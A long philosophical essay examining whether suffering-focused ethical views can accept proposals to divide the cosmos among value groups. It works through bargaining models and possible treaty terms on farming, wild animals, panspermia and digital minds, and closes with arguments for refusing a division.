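# Can people who want to prevent suffering everywhere accept a divided cosmos?

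## Suffering-focused views and proposals to divide the cosmos

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or special importance to preventing suffering. Proposals to divide the cosmos come from a separate literature on what people should do with the resources of space if technology ever lets them settle other stars and galaxies. People disagree about what would be worth building there, and several writers have suggested that each group take a region and run it according to its own values. Because space is so large, such a division looks generous to almost everyone, but less so to people whose main aim is to prevent suffering. They care about suffering wherever it happens, and most of it could happen in regions that belong to others.

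### The views and the people who hold them

Most people with suffering-focused views are pluralists, who think that happiness, love or a person's own projects matter too. So the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, uses "suffering-focused" as an umbrella term in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). The views differ in how much the other things count.

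Negative utilitarians want to minimise total suffering. In the absolute form of this view, nothing else has value, so a galaxy full of happy people who never suffer is worth the same as an empty one.

People who hold a lexical threshold view accept that happiness has value and can outweigh mild suffering, such as a headache. But they think no amount of other goods can outweigh suffering above a certain intensity. "Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

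On weighted views, enough good can always outweigh suffering. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an act that causes more suffering is acceptable on these views only if it also produces a much greater amount of good.

An invented case shows where they part. Suppose settlers could fill an empty planet with people who would have, between them, 2,000 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering as bad as torture. The absolute negative utilitarian would leave the planet empty, and would do the same if the 10 units were toothache. The holder of a lexical threshold view would leave it empty because of the torture, but might well settle it if toothache were the only problem. Someone who counts suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness gets 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 and settles the planet; at a weight of 300 the sum is −1,000 and she does not. (Nobody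 has a scale that yields such units. They only make the structure visible.)

To argue that nothing can make up for the worst suffering, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks readers to choose between dying painlessly now and undergoing a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality and then a painless death. Many people would refuse the week of torture. The Center concedes that some would accept it, but replies that accepting the deal for oneself does not show that one may make it for others, when one being is tortured and a different one gets the bliss. That seems right, but it is mainly a point about who bears the suffering, and a critic could agree with it without thinking that suffering has any special weight.

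A second thought experiment involves two planets. One is empty, and 1,000 miserable beings live on the other. You can fly to the empty planet and bring a million happy beings into existence, or fly to the inhabited one and give the thousand the means to live happily. The Center expects that most people would go to the thousand first. A sceptic can attribute this to a preference for existing beings over possible ones. The Center replies that this preference disappears if the new beings would be miserable, because hardly anyone would create a million miserable beings to keep a thousand existing ones happy. So potential suffering seems to count in full, while potential happiness does not.

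Philosophers have built several positions on that asymmetry. Christoph Fehige holds that we are obliged to satisfy the preferences beings have, but not to create new beings with satisfied preferences. David Benatar argues that it is better never to have come into existence. The much older Buddhist and Epicurean traditions hold a related view, that the best state is freedom from craving and pain, and that more pleasure adds little to it. Classical utilitarians disagree with all of these positions. They weigh happiness and suffering on one scale, and would accept some risk of terrible outcomes for a good enough chance of a flourishing future.

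Suffering-focused views fit awkwardly with any division of the cosmos because they apply everywhere. In *Suffering Focused Ethics* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding imagines a passer-by who could rescue someone from torment in a nearby house at no risk to himself, then asks whether it should matter who the sufferer is or how close by. Anyone who answers no holds a universe-wide value, meaning one that depends on what happens in every region, including regions that its holder does not control. To that person, suffering matters equally on either side of a border, which only affects who can act to prevent it.

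Much recent work in this tradition concerns s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's conference talk *S-risks* (2017) compared them in severity to factory farming, but with a larger scope. The Center's later guide defines them slightly differently, as risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", which measures the suffering against the size of the whole future instead of Earth's past. The two definitions can give different results at the scale of galaxies. If one region in ten million were filled with suffering, it might hold more suffering than all of Earth's history and still be a tiny part of the whole. That would count as an s-risk under the first definition but perhaps not under the second.

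S-risks could come about through deliberate harm, but also as by-products of large projects or through natural processes that nobody stops. The guide again uses factory farming as its precedent. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and was killing about 70 billion a year by 2020, though nobody set out to make animals suffer. If the cosmos were divided, a well-meaning group could therefore still run a region with a great deal of suffering in it.

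### Three proposals for a division

The most systematic proposal comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but cannot do moral reasoning, and ask what humans should wish for. They propose asking it to preserve Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and to "radically optimize" the rest of the accessible cosmos for some conception of moral value. They leave open where the boundary should be, what to optimise for, and how people inside it should live.

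Baum and Owe argue mainly from the size of the universe. The Milky Way has an estimated 10^11 to 10^12 stars, and the universe has about as many galaxies. The optimisers would therefore lose little if the preservers got the entire Milky Way, even if only a small part of the universe is reachable. The preservers would give up little that they already have, since Earth has so far sent out only five interstellar probes. Baum and Owe acknowledge that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar division in 2014, in which nearly all of the accessible universe would be turned into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while humans kept the Milky Way.

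Since people also disagree about what to optimise for, Baum and Owe describe a variant that they call a "pienary". It divides the cosmos beyond Earth like a pie, with one slice for each set of moral values, and the slices need not be equal. A suffering-focused group would presumably get a slice. They also note that the fairness of any such deal is limited, because a just process should arguably take account of everyone it affects, and the beings who will one day live in the slices cannot take part in the negotiations. Baum's *Publications* page lists a later article with the same title, under his name alone, in the journal *Futures* for April 2026.

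A similar picture appears in *Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought. Suppose most people have fairly common-sense values, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could make the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the total utilitarians could take all the other accessible galaxies. Each group would then get a future very close to the best it could imagine.

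Forethought expects groups to get much of what they want through trade, even when one group is much smaller than the other. It compares the smaller group to a collector who wants every known Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny part of the world's wealth, but he can acquire most of those coins because the other owners would rather have his money. When both sides trade for ethical reasons, each because its own moral view says the trade makes the world better, the exchange is called a moral trade. In Forethought's example, Bob, who cares about litter, agrees to recycle if Annie, who cares about recycling, stops littering. Forethought is much less hopeful about trade between groups whose values are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. In the galaxy example, both parties want to build something, and neither objects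 to what the other builds.

The third proposal is the essay *Stratified Utopia*, published online in October 2025. It sorts values into two clusters. "Mundane" values concern things like friends, children and weekend parties; they can be satisfied at a human scale and attach to the near future and to physical places. "Exotic" values, such as the wish to maximise total wellbeing, grow with the resources available and are indifferent to date, distance and whether a mind runs on neurons or on a computer. *Stratified Utopia* would divide space into shells around the Earth, with the most mundane values at the centre and more exotic ones further out. The innermost shell would be today's world without factory farming, extreme poverty and similar atrocities. Virtual worlds would lie several shells out, and near the edge there might be vast numbers of small minds in constant euphoria. The essay gives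 something like this outcome a probability of about 5%, based on four premises with probabilities of 75%, 50%, 45% and 30%, and defends it more as an attractive future than as a likely one.

### The bargain in numbers

A footnote to the essay sets the bargain out as a small model. Let x be the share of near resources that goes to people with exotic values, and y their share of distant resources. The two sides then have these utilities:

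U_m = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) for the mundane side

U_e = x + 100y for the exotic side

Each side values one kind of resource a hundred times as much as the other. If they fail to agree, each gets half of everything, an outcome called the disagreement point.

| Outcome | x | y | U_m | U_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (no agreement) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Near resources to the mundane side, distant ones to the exotic side | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
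| The reverse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Starting from the equal split, the mundane side gives up its half of the distant resources, which it values at 0.5, and receives the other half of the near resources, which it values at 50. Each side gains 49.5 from the trade.

No other division does better for both sides. Their utilities add up to 101 − 99x + 99y, which reaches its maximum of 200 when x is 0 and y is 1. The disagreement point already provides 101 of that, so the two gains cannot add up to more than 99. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in bargaining theory, picks the outcome with the largest product of the gains. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so each side gains 49.5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, under which each side gains in proportion to its largest possible gain, gives the same answer here because the problem is symmetric between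 the two sides.

All of this is sound, but it assumes that neither side cares what the other does with its share. Each side's utility formula counts only the resources that side holds. A distant galaxy held by the exotic side therefore adds zero to U_m, whether it contains bliss, bare rock or torture. That may be roughly accurate for somebody who mostly wants a good life near home. The whole surplus of the bargain comes from this indifference, since each side can give away what it barely wants without considering what happens to it afterwards.

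### A universe-wide value in the same bargain

Suppose that 100 regions would each contain 10 units of suffering if the groups that expect to run them did so, for a total of 1,000. If a suffering-focused group obtains five of these regions and leaves them empty, it prevents 50 units and the total falls to 950. Although the group has complete control of its territory and has used it perfectly by its own standards, 95% of the suffering it set out to prevent still happens.

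Total utilitarians also care about the whole universe, yet a division suits them rather well because they can fill every galaxy they hold with happy beings, and each one adds to the total they care about. The best an absolute negative utilitarian can do with a region is keep suffering out of it, so her own territory can never be worth more than zero to her. Everything else she has at stake lies in territory she does not own. In the example, the result depends on how many regions her group holds and how much suffering each of the other regions contains. A plain division settles how many regions her group gets but leaves the suffering in the others entirely up to the people who hold them.

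Whether someone can accept a division depends partly on which suffering-focused view she holds. Someone with a lexical threshold is in much the same position as the absolute negative utilitarian if the 10 units of suffering lie above it, because no happiness in the region can then outweigh them. On a weighted view, other people's regions may be good on balance. If each region contains 2,000 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering, and suffering counts 100 times as much, the region is worth 1,000, and a holder of this view would rather see it settled than empty. She would fill her own five regions with happy people and keep the suffering out, making each worth 2,000. She can therefore accept a division more easily, though she will still think that each of the other 95 regions falls 1,000 short of what it could have been.

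The 10 units are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If other groups would keep their regions nearly free of suffering anyway, the suffering-focused group loses very little by accepting a division. If a few regions would be far worse than the rest, the group's prospects depend on whether it happens to control those regions.

A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* raised a version of this problem, objecting that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative", meaning that each person considers the other's utopia worse than nothing. The commenter gave the example of one person who regards the natural world as a pit of suffering and another who thinks life in a fully AI-managed environment would be a kind of torture. The commenter wrote that these two people cannot compromise at all.

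The *Stratified Utopia* author replied that the essay's claim was about the values people actually have. The author brought up Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about wild animal suffering and has modelled bargaining between groups with opposed values. Negative utilitarians like Tomasik, the author argued, are typically sensitive to scale and concerned with the long term, so "they'd care far more about the distal resources", meaning the distant ones. The author admitted having no good answer for someone who cared only about whether any suffering exists on Earth, but thought that such people were rare. The critic still objected that Tomasik exists, as do people who find intrinsic value in wild nature, and that somebody is bound to lose out in any given future.

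The reply has some force against the critic's own example. If the dispute is about nature on Earth, then Earth is a very small part of what a scale-sensitive person has at stake, and Tomasik could let the nature-lovers keep it without giving up much. But the reply does not meet the more general objection. Suffering-focused people may care mostly about distant resources, but that does not determine who will hold those resources or what the holders will do with them. If a suffering-focused group were the only party with exotic values, it could take 99 of the 100 regions and bring the total down from 1,000 to 10, and the author would be right. In the essay, though, the outer shells go to exotic values of many kinds, and Baum and Owe's pie has a slice for each. Distant regions held by others can contain suffering like any other region, so a group that cares more about distant resources also has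 more to lose there.

*Stratified Utopia* also offers a test that illustrates the difficulty. Its "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle" holds that nobody in the best future should mourn the loss of something. A negative utilitarian who gets five regions free of suffering out of a hundred would still have much to mourn. The paper also proposes firewalls that would block information from the outer shells so that life further in can keep its familiar character. These would not help her, because she cares whether suffering occurs, even if she never hears about it.

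### Two ways to accept a division

She may still have reason to accept a division. Suppose that without an agreement her group gets no territory and all 100 regions go ahead as planned. There would then be 1,000 units of suffering without the deal and 950 with it, so she has good reason to sign. She would be accepting the division as a bargain, which she prefers to the likely alternative while still wanting other regions to change. Accepting it as final is a much larger step, because she would give up any further claim on what the other 95 regions do, including her standing to object if one of them later fills up with suffering.

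The arithmetic supports accepting the bargain but not treating it as final, because the remaining 950 units still count against the outcome after the signing. Anyone who accepts a division as final therefore needs a further reason, such as respect for other communities' right to govern themselves. A pluralist may have such a reason, but an absolute negative utilitarian cannot value such respect in itself and could only argue that it leads to less suffering in the end.

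In ordinary politics people can leave this distinction vague because most settlements are eventually renegotiated, but the settlements discussed here may not be. *Stratified Utopia* includes persistence among its four premises and imagines binding agreements or constitutional structures that would be hard to reverse. Forethought thinks that advanced AI could make contracts "iron-clad". Under such a contract, a group that had accepted the division only as a bargain would still want change but have no way to pursue it. It could influence the other 95 regions only before signing, by making its consent depend on what the other groups agreed to do there.

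## What they would ask of other regions: animals and digital minds

Before signing, a suffering-focused group would want terms covering everything in the other 95 regions that might suffer. Going by what people have proposed to do in space, that would include farm and laboratory animals, wild animals, and digital minds, which run on computers and may be able to have experiences. Some terms would require the other regions to give up almost nothing, while others would forbid what a region's founders went there to do.

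How much a region gives up by accepting a term depends on whether the suffering is a side effect, a natural process or deliberate. *Review of the book: Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst* (Rozas, 2023) says that Baumann sorts s-risks this way in his 2022 book. A region that removes a side effect normally loses some money or efficiency, while a sadist who has to stop loses what he wanted. Ending natural suffering can be a large loss or a small one, depending on whether the region's people treasure wild nature or simply never got round to changing it. A rough test is whether an imitation that feels nothing would satisfy them. For example, beef grown in a vat would satisfy somebody who wants the taste, but not somebody who wants meat from a real cow.

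### Farms and laboratories

The simplest demand is that nobody carry factory farming into space. This demand may be needed even among people who can settle other galaxies and could surely grow meat without animals. In the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, the philosopher Gary O'Brien (2024) argues that the end of animal farming depends on people's values as well as their technology. Consumers who prefer "natural" or "authentic" products might keep animal farming going indefinitely, even when a synthetic alternative is available. He also expects new uses for animals. Breeders may raise genetically modified animals for organ transplants, and researchers already use animals with deliberately impaired immune systems. Better gene editing could produce many more kinds of modified animals.

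A region whose people only want to eat well would give up little. If they care about eating authentic meat, they could keep small herds in good conditions and kill the animals painlessly, at a higher price. Someone with a lexical threshold view could accept those herds as long as nothing in the animals' lives came near agony. An absolute negative utilitarian would still object, because even well-kept cows fall ill and break legs, but she would probably have more urgent requests. Laboratories would work somewhat more slowly and perhaps with less certainty, since tissue that feels nothing may not react to a drug as a whole animal does.

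### Wild animals and new biospheres

Farm animals are a small share of all sentient animals. O'Brien estimates that there are at least 10 trillion sentient vertebrates other than humans, and perhaps more than a quadrillion. The lower figure is over 140 times the 70 billion land animals the meat industry kills each year. He supposes that ten trillion wild animals die each year after just one minute of net suffering each, for example from starvation or predation. Their suffering would add up to about 19 million years (O'Brien gives 18.2 million) for every year that passes on Earth. With a quadrillion deaths, it would be a hundred times as much.

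New ecosystems on other planets would add to this. One way to start them is directed panspermia, sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that a complex biosphere evolves. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, O'Brien (2022) argues that if sentient animals evolve, we have strong reasons to expect the mission to do more harm than good.

His argument starts from the fact that most animals have far more young than can survive. A trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000, according to *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022). If the number of bullfrogs stays roughly constant, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed, and thousands of others die first. In O'Brien's thesis, *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility*, the typical wild animal has dozens, hundreds or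 thousands of siblings, gets no care from its parents, and starves or is killed by a predator within hours or days. O'Brien assumes that such a life contains a painful death and little or no pleasure, and that lives like it outnumber the good ones.

He then extends the argument to other planets. Natural selection favours traits that leave the most surviving descendants, whether or not those traits cause suffering. This leads to huge broods, scarcity and conflict between species, so he expects them, and the suffering they bring, wherever life evolves in the same way.

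Another argument, from O'Brien, is that people who create sentient beings have duties to them that nobody can carry out across interstellar distances and over evolutionary time. This argument does not depend on adding up pleasure and pain, so it might persuade people in other regions who reject suffering-focused ethics altogether. It has less force against settlers who transform a planet and then stay to look after its animals.

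The factual steps are open to doubt. Sivula notes that many eggs never develop into anything sentient, although a large number do, and that researchers still dispute whether suffering dominates nature on Earth. Consciousness might also be a local anomaly. But an unsigned draft paper, *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, argues that Earth is the only case observed so far, and that nothing about it suggests animals elsewhere would suffer less. It also proposes that evolution selects for pain directly, because pain steers animals away from injury and disease, and there is some evidence that punishment guides behaviour better than reward. One planet is weak evidence for a claim about all of them. But a group deciding whether to seed a thousand planets cannot remove the microbes once they have spread, and it can wait for better evidence before deciding.

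The suffering-focused group would ask other regions not to start biospheres in which animals could evolve. People who only want somewhere to live could agree to this and still get most of what they want, because making a planet more livable doesn't require animals. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, reports that even the early stages of making Mars habitable would help settlers, since a denser atmosphere would shield them from cosmic rays and reduce their need for pressure suits.

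People who value life for its own sake would lose more. Tomasik describes the "panbiotic ethics" of Michael Mautner, a supporter of panspermia who wants to maximise the amount of life in the galaxy, measured in kilograms of living matter multiplied by the years it lasts. On this measure a forest counts for as much as the same mass of antelope, so Mautner could achieve much of what he wants with plants and microbes alone. However, he adds that we may wish to maximise conscious life. His microbes might also evolve into animals if nobody interfered. To prevent this, his region would have to watch over its planets for billions of years or give up seeding them.

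Other regions would give up less by delaying the seeding of planets with life than by banning it. *To seed or not to seed* (Soryl and Sandberg, 2025) calls for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until people can predict its long-term outcomes. Sivula thinks that seeding planets could be extremely good or extremely bad, and he would also wait for more research. The main reason he gives for hurrying is that humanity might go extinct before sending any life out. That worry is much weaker in a cosmos where people have already settled a hundred regions.

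No region with people in it could promise never to release microbes. O'Brien points out that it is very difficult to sterilise a spacecraft completely, and essentially impossible to remove the millions of microbes that live on and in an astronaut. A workable agreement would have to deal with whatever grows from the microbes that escape.

Some regions might want to recreate whole ecosystems from Earth, including predators. The suffering-focused group would ask these regions to alter the animals or have fewer of them. O'Brien thinks that ending wild animal suffering would probably require genetic editing, so that animals have fewer young and harm one another less, and a knowledge of ecosystems that is likely decades away. A region that wanted scenery and a variety of species might accept the result. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests that some nature-lovers would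 be content with lifelike robot animals whose capacity to suffer switches off when a predator catches them. But a deep ecologist, who thinks that respecting nature includes respecting its painful killings, would lose what she cares about.

She might retort that anyone who objects to new wildernesses should also want the existing ones destroyed. The draft paper calls this the "logger argument" and rejects it on the grounds that we can condemn people for conceiving a child they intend to abandon and still not want to kill orphans. That is a good answer for pluralists, who have other reasons not to kill. An absolute negative utilitarian cannot use it so easily. She would have to point to further effects, such as how exterminating wild animals would change people's attitudes, and hope that these outweigh the suffering that extermination would prevent.

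### Digital minds

Nobody knows whether a computer can have experiences, but people who study the question take the possibility seriously. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI and policy specialists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and professional forecasters. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents also considered a scenario in which the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. Their median estimate was that, within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans.

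Caviola and Saad asked people to rate the total welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 who answered gave a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4, and about 20% of them expected a negative total. This is only limited comfort to a suffering-focused reader, because total welfare can be positive even if some digital minds suffer a great deal.

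Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They also told respondents to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so the forecasts leave out simpler systems. Those systems may include most suffering subroutines, which are parts of a useful computation that themselves suffer.

In Tomasik's example of a suffering subroutine, a company trains robots by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. The algorithm is extremely effective, but it makes the robots suffer. The suffering is purely a side effect, so a region that gave up the algorithm would lose only the extra cost of using a gentler one. Tomasik also describes a milder term, which would let the company use the painful algorithm only after showing an ethics committee a clear need. Either term would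 have to cover training as well as the finished product. Caviola and Saad's median respondent expected 10% of digital minds' welfare to occur before anyone puts them to use, but the mean was 23%, and some respondents thought that training might contain most of the intense experiences.

Some respondents worried that digital minds made for labour might be bored, frustrated or unable to shape their own lives, and that developers who aimed only at usefulness would neglect their happiness. Others expected happy workers to be more productive and easier to sell. If they are right, a region would benefit from meeting the demand to treat its digital workers well. The suffering-focused group would be equally satisfied with machines that do the work without feeling anything. That might be the easiest solution, unless some skills require consciousness.

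A region might also create such minds without knowing it. Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital minds humans would create on purpose. The median answer was 37%, but many answers were close to zero and many others were close to 100%. If most digital minds are created by accident, a promise not to create suffering ones is of little use without a duty to look for them.

Experiments are harder to give up. Rozas reports that Baumann thinks the most efficient and reliable way to get accurate results in some fields might be to experiment on astronomical numbers of artificial beings. Under a ban, researchers would have to accept slower or less certain answers. In research on pain itself, they could not use substitutes that feel nothing, so some of the knowledge would be out of reach.

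Simulated worlds could contain suffering in the background. Tomasik imagines descendants of today's nature-lovers exploring a virtual copy of the ancient Earth, with wild animals whose digital brains are realistic enough that they suffer when eaten. He also mentions game monsters that exist to be fought, biologists' simulations of evolution, and insects in a virtual living room. For games, the region could use characters that only act as if they were in pain, and players might never notice. But some environmentalists might want simulated nature for its own sake, with no human visitors, and animals that felt nothing would be worthless to them.

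Utilitarians who want to fill their region with happiness could also end up simulating animals. O'Brien notes that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 70 million. If the resources needed to build a digital mind are proportional to its number of neurons, the resources for one digital human would be enough to build about 1,200 digital mice. The suffering-focused group would not object to mice that were always happy, but it would want to be sure that they were, because a mistake in the design of one mouse would recur in every copy.

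The remaining demand is that nobody use digital minds for cruelty or punishment. Sadists could be given convincing puppets that feel nothing, but this would not satisfy those who want real pain. Retribution is a harder case because its supporters act on principle. A community might believe that a murderer deserves to suffer, and continue his sentence in digital form. It could agree to confine him painlessly, but it would then believe that justice had not been done. Computers could also make punishment very fast. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions in the field, mentions that a digital mind might conceivably live through many lifetimes in a few hours. At a thousand times human speed, a prisoner would serve a year in about nine hours. Even a small region could therefore produce an enormous amount of suffering, so a suffering-focused group could not safely ignore it.

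### How the demands vary with the view

Different suffering-focused views would lead to different terms for the same practice. For example, a region might be able to train its robots by any of three methods. The invented figures below show how much happiness its people would get from the robots under each method, and how much the robots would suffer. The last three columns give the balance when suffering counts 10, 100 or 300 times as much as happiness.

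| Method | Happiness | Suffering | Weight 10 | Weight 100 | Weight 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2,000 | 10 units, as bad as torture | 1,900 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Moderate | 1,900 | 4 units, all mild | 1,860 | 1,500 | 700 |
| Painless | 1,000 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An absolute negative utilitarian would ask for the painless method. She would be equally satisfied if the region closed the factory, because she gives no weight to its people's enjoyment. Someone with a lexical threshold view would rule out the fast method and then choose the moderate one, because 1,900 units of happiness outweigh 4 units of mild discomfort.

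What a person with a weighted view would ask for depends on how heavily she weights suffering against happiness. At a weight of 10, the fast method is best and she asks for no change, because switching to the moderate method would prevent 6 units of suffering, which count as 60, but lose 100 units of happiness. At a weight of 100 the moderate method is best, and at 300 the painless one is. The best method changes at weights of about 17 and 225. She counts the other region's losses as losses by her own standards too, so she asks only for reductions in suffering that outweigh them.

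The views differ sharply over a future Rozas describes, in which people spread through the universe and have wonderful lives, apart from a very mild unpleasant sensation that each of them feels for a few minutes. Rozas uses this case to argue against Baumann's definition of s-risks, which depends on the total amount of suffering and so classes this future as a very serious s-risk. If the population were large enough, an absolute negative utilitarian would ask as much of these regions as of a torture chamber. Someone with a threshold view would leave them alone, as would most people with weighted views.

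For wild animals, however, the absolute and threshold views have nearly the same implications. Starving or being killed by a predator is probably above most people's thresholds, so someone with a threshold view could hardly accept an unmodified ecosystem. The draft paper mentions animals burning alive in wildfires as suffering that, on some views, no amount of pleasure could make up for. For someone with a weighted view, the answer depends on how much pleasure animals feel, and the draft cites writers who think nature may contain more pleasure than suffering. If so, someone who places a modest weight on suffering might leave the ecosystem as it is.

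Uncertainty makes threshold views more demanding. If a training method has a one-in-a-million chance of causing torture-like suffering, then on a strict reading of such a view, removing that chance takes priority over any amount of ordinary benefit. Someone who holds the view would then demand precautions against remote possibilities, and would ask for almost as much as someone who holds the absolute view. She can avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, but then she has to specify a cutoff.

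### Which systems can suffer?

Two regions could sign the same rule, follow it in good faith and still treat the same system in opposite ways. Suppose both promise never to put a digital mind in agony, but most people in the first region think that any system organised like a suffering brain suffers, while most people in the second think that only living tissue can feel. The second region might run Tomasik's painful algorithm on a trillion machines and sincerely believe it had kept its promise.

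Caviola and Saad's respondents expected this kind of disagreement within ordinary countries. The median forecast was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist, 50% would support basic protection from harm for them, and 30% would support civil rights such as self-ownership. They also expected most people to underestimate how much digital minds can be harmed or benefited. So even two regions that agreed a system was conscious might disagree about how much it suffers. The survey concerned countries whose citizens argue with one another in public. Disagreement could easily grow larger between regions that each attract people of one outlook.

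Self-interest would make matters worse. One respondent commented that people may believe digital minds would deserve rights but have economic reasons not to grant them to the systems they use. They could resolve this conflict by concluding that those systems are not digital minds. If whole regions did this, those with the most painful algorithms would be among the most likely to deny that the rule applied to them.

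Evidence might not settle the dispute. Respondents pointed out that nobody has a reliable test for subjective experience in artificial systems. One could ask the systems themselves, and the median respondent thought it 88% likely that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim to have experiences. But companies might train conscious systems to deny having experiences, and unconscious systems might falsely claim to have them. Better science could narrow the disagreement, but if conscious and unconscious systems behave identically, their behavior won't show which are conscious.

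The same problem arises with animals. O'Brien counts all vertebrates as sentient, and fish make up a large part of his total. Bristlemouths, which are small deep-sea fish, may number in the quadrillions. A region that doubted whether fish feel pain could accept every demand about animals and still fill an ocean with fish.

Regions might also need to agree on how to count minds. Caviola and Saad's respondents mentioned parallel copies of one program, minds that merge their memories, and dormant copies that wake occasionally. If a treaty allowed a region a fixed number of painful experiments, it would matter greatly whether a thousand identical runs counted as one subject or a thousand.

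One remedy would be to list forbidden methods, such as particular training algorithms, without mentioning suffering. A region can tell whether it runs a listed algorithm without settling any question about consciousness. But the list would need constant revision as engineers invented new methods. A region that believed its machines felt nothing would also be paying more for gentler training that, in its view, benefited no one.

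Alternatively, the rule could depend on the strength of the evidence. Caviola and Saad define a digital mind as a computer system that is capable of subjective experience, but the regions disagree about which systems have that capacity. The essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal* instead counts an AI system as a digital mind if there is enough evidence that its interests matter morally. Two regions that disagreed about whether a system suffers might still agree on how much evidence should trigger protection. The suffering-focused group would want a low threshold, because a needless precaution only wastes some resources, while a missed case could leave a trillion minds in pain. A region whose economy ran on such systems would want a much higher threshold.

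## The case for refusing a division

Other regions would probably reject some of these terms, especially those that forbid what their founders went there to do. A suffering-focused group would then have to decide whether to sign anyway. It could argue that it should refuse because no division of space is acceptable while any region contains severe suffering.

### Borders and victims

Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, interviews David Pearce, a British philosopher and negative utilitarian who has argued since 1995 for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. Pearce says that people in agony can feel that it is bad and don't need a theory to know it. Since nothing makes his own agony special, he concludes that agony is bad for any being anywhere. He argues that people who could feel everyone's pain at once would act to stop it as quickly as they would pull their own hands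 out of a fire.

A sceptic can accept that agony feels bad to the person in it and still deny that anyone else has a reason to stop it. Pearce replies that the sceptic would act differently if his brain were linked to the sufferer's. That may be true, but it is only a claim about what people would do if they shared the pain. The case against a division doesn't have to refute this sceptic, because most groups at the negotiating table would agree that a stranger's agony matters. They can hardly claim that it matters less in region 40 than in region 41 when they drew the line between the two themselves.

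The victims also never agreed to the division, because, as Baum and Owe noted, the regions' future inhabitants cannot take part in the negotiations. If a suffering-focused group trades its say over region 40 for region 41, the victims in region 40 lose a possible rescuer and get nothing in return. The philosopher Karl Popper objected to this kind of trade, writing that "we should never attempt to balance anybody's misery against somebody else's happiness" (quoted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*).

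The argument from consent has limits. Future beings can't consent to outside interference either, or to a treaty that prevents their existence. The argument also doesn't apply to suffering that people choose, so it gives no reason to interfere with a region of mountaineers or ascetics who are free to leave.

### One tortured life among a hundred regions

People with a lexical threshold view can add that the happiness in other regions does nothing to make up for the worst suffering in one. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, states a version of this view formally. He supposes that there is a level of lifetime welfare, L_tortured, so low that for any population X, and any population Y made up entirely of good lives,

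X ≻ X + Y + [L_tortured]

The symbol ≻ means "is morally better than", and the brackets stand for a single life at that level. Let X be everyone who exists before anyone settles space, and let Y be all the happy settlers of a hundred regions. If settling those regions also leads to one tortured life in region 40, it would have been better to leave all hundred empty.

Mogensen derives this from two premises that many people accept separately. The first is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living. The second is that enough lives not worth living can outweigh any number of good lives, even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

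He then has to extend the argument from ten billion tortured lives to one. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. Then two would be no worse than 2k, and so on up to ten billion, which would be no worse than ten billion times k. That contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh all the happiness in the hundred regions. One tortured life is worse than that many slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the happiness too.

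The multiplication works only if the ranking of two populations doesn't depend on who else exists, an assumption called separability. Someone who hoped that 99 blissful regions would dilute the misery of the hundredth might want to reject this assumption, for example by judging the cosmos on its average welfare. But then the value of what we do here would depend on welfare in parts of space and time that we can't affect. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that research on ancient Egypt would become relevant to whether we should have children.

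Mogensen's proof also assumes that any two populations can be compared. Without that assumption, he can show only that some larger number of tortured lives cannot be compensated for. This makes little practical difference to settlers who fill whole galaxies, since they could easily reach that number.

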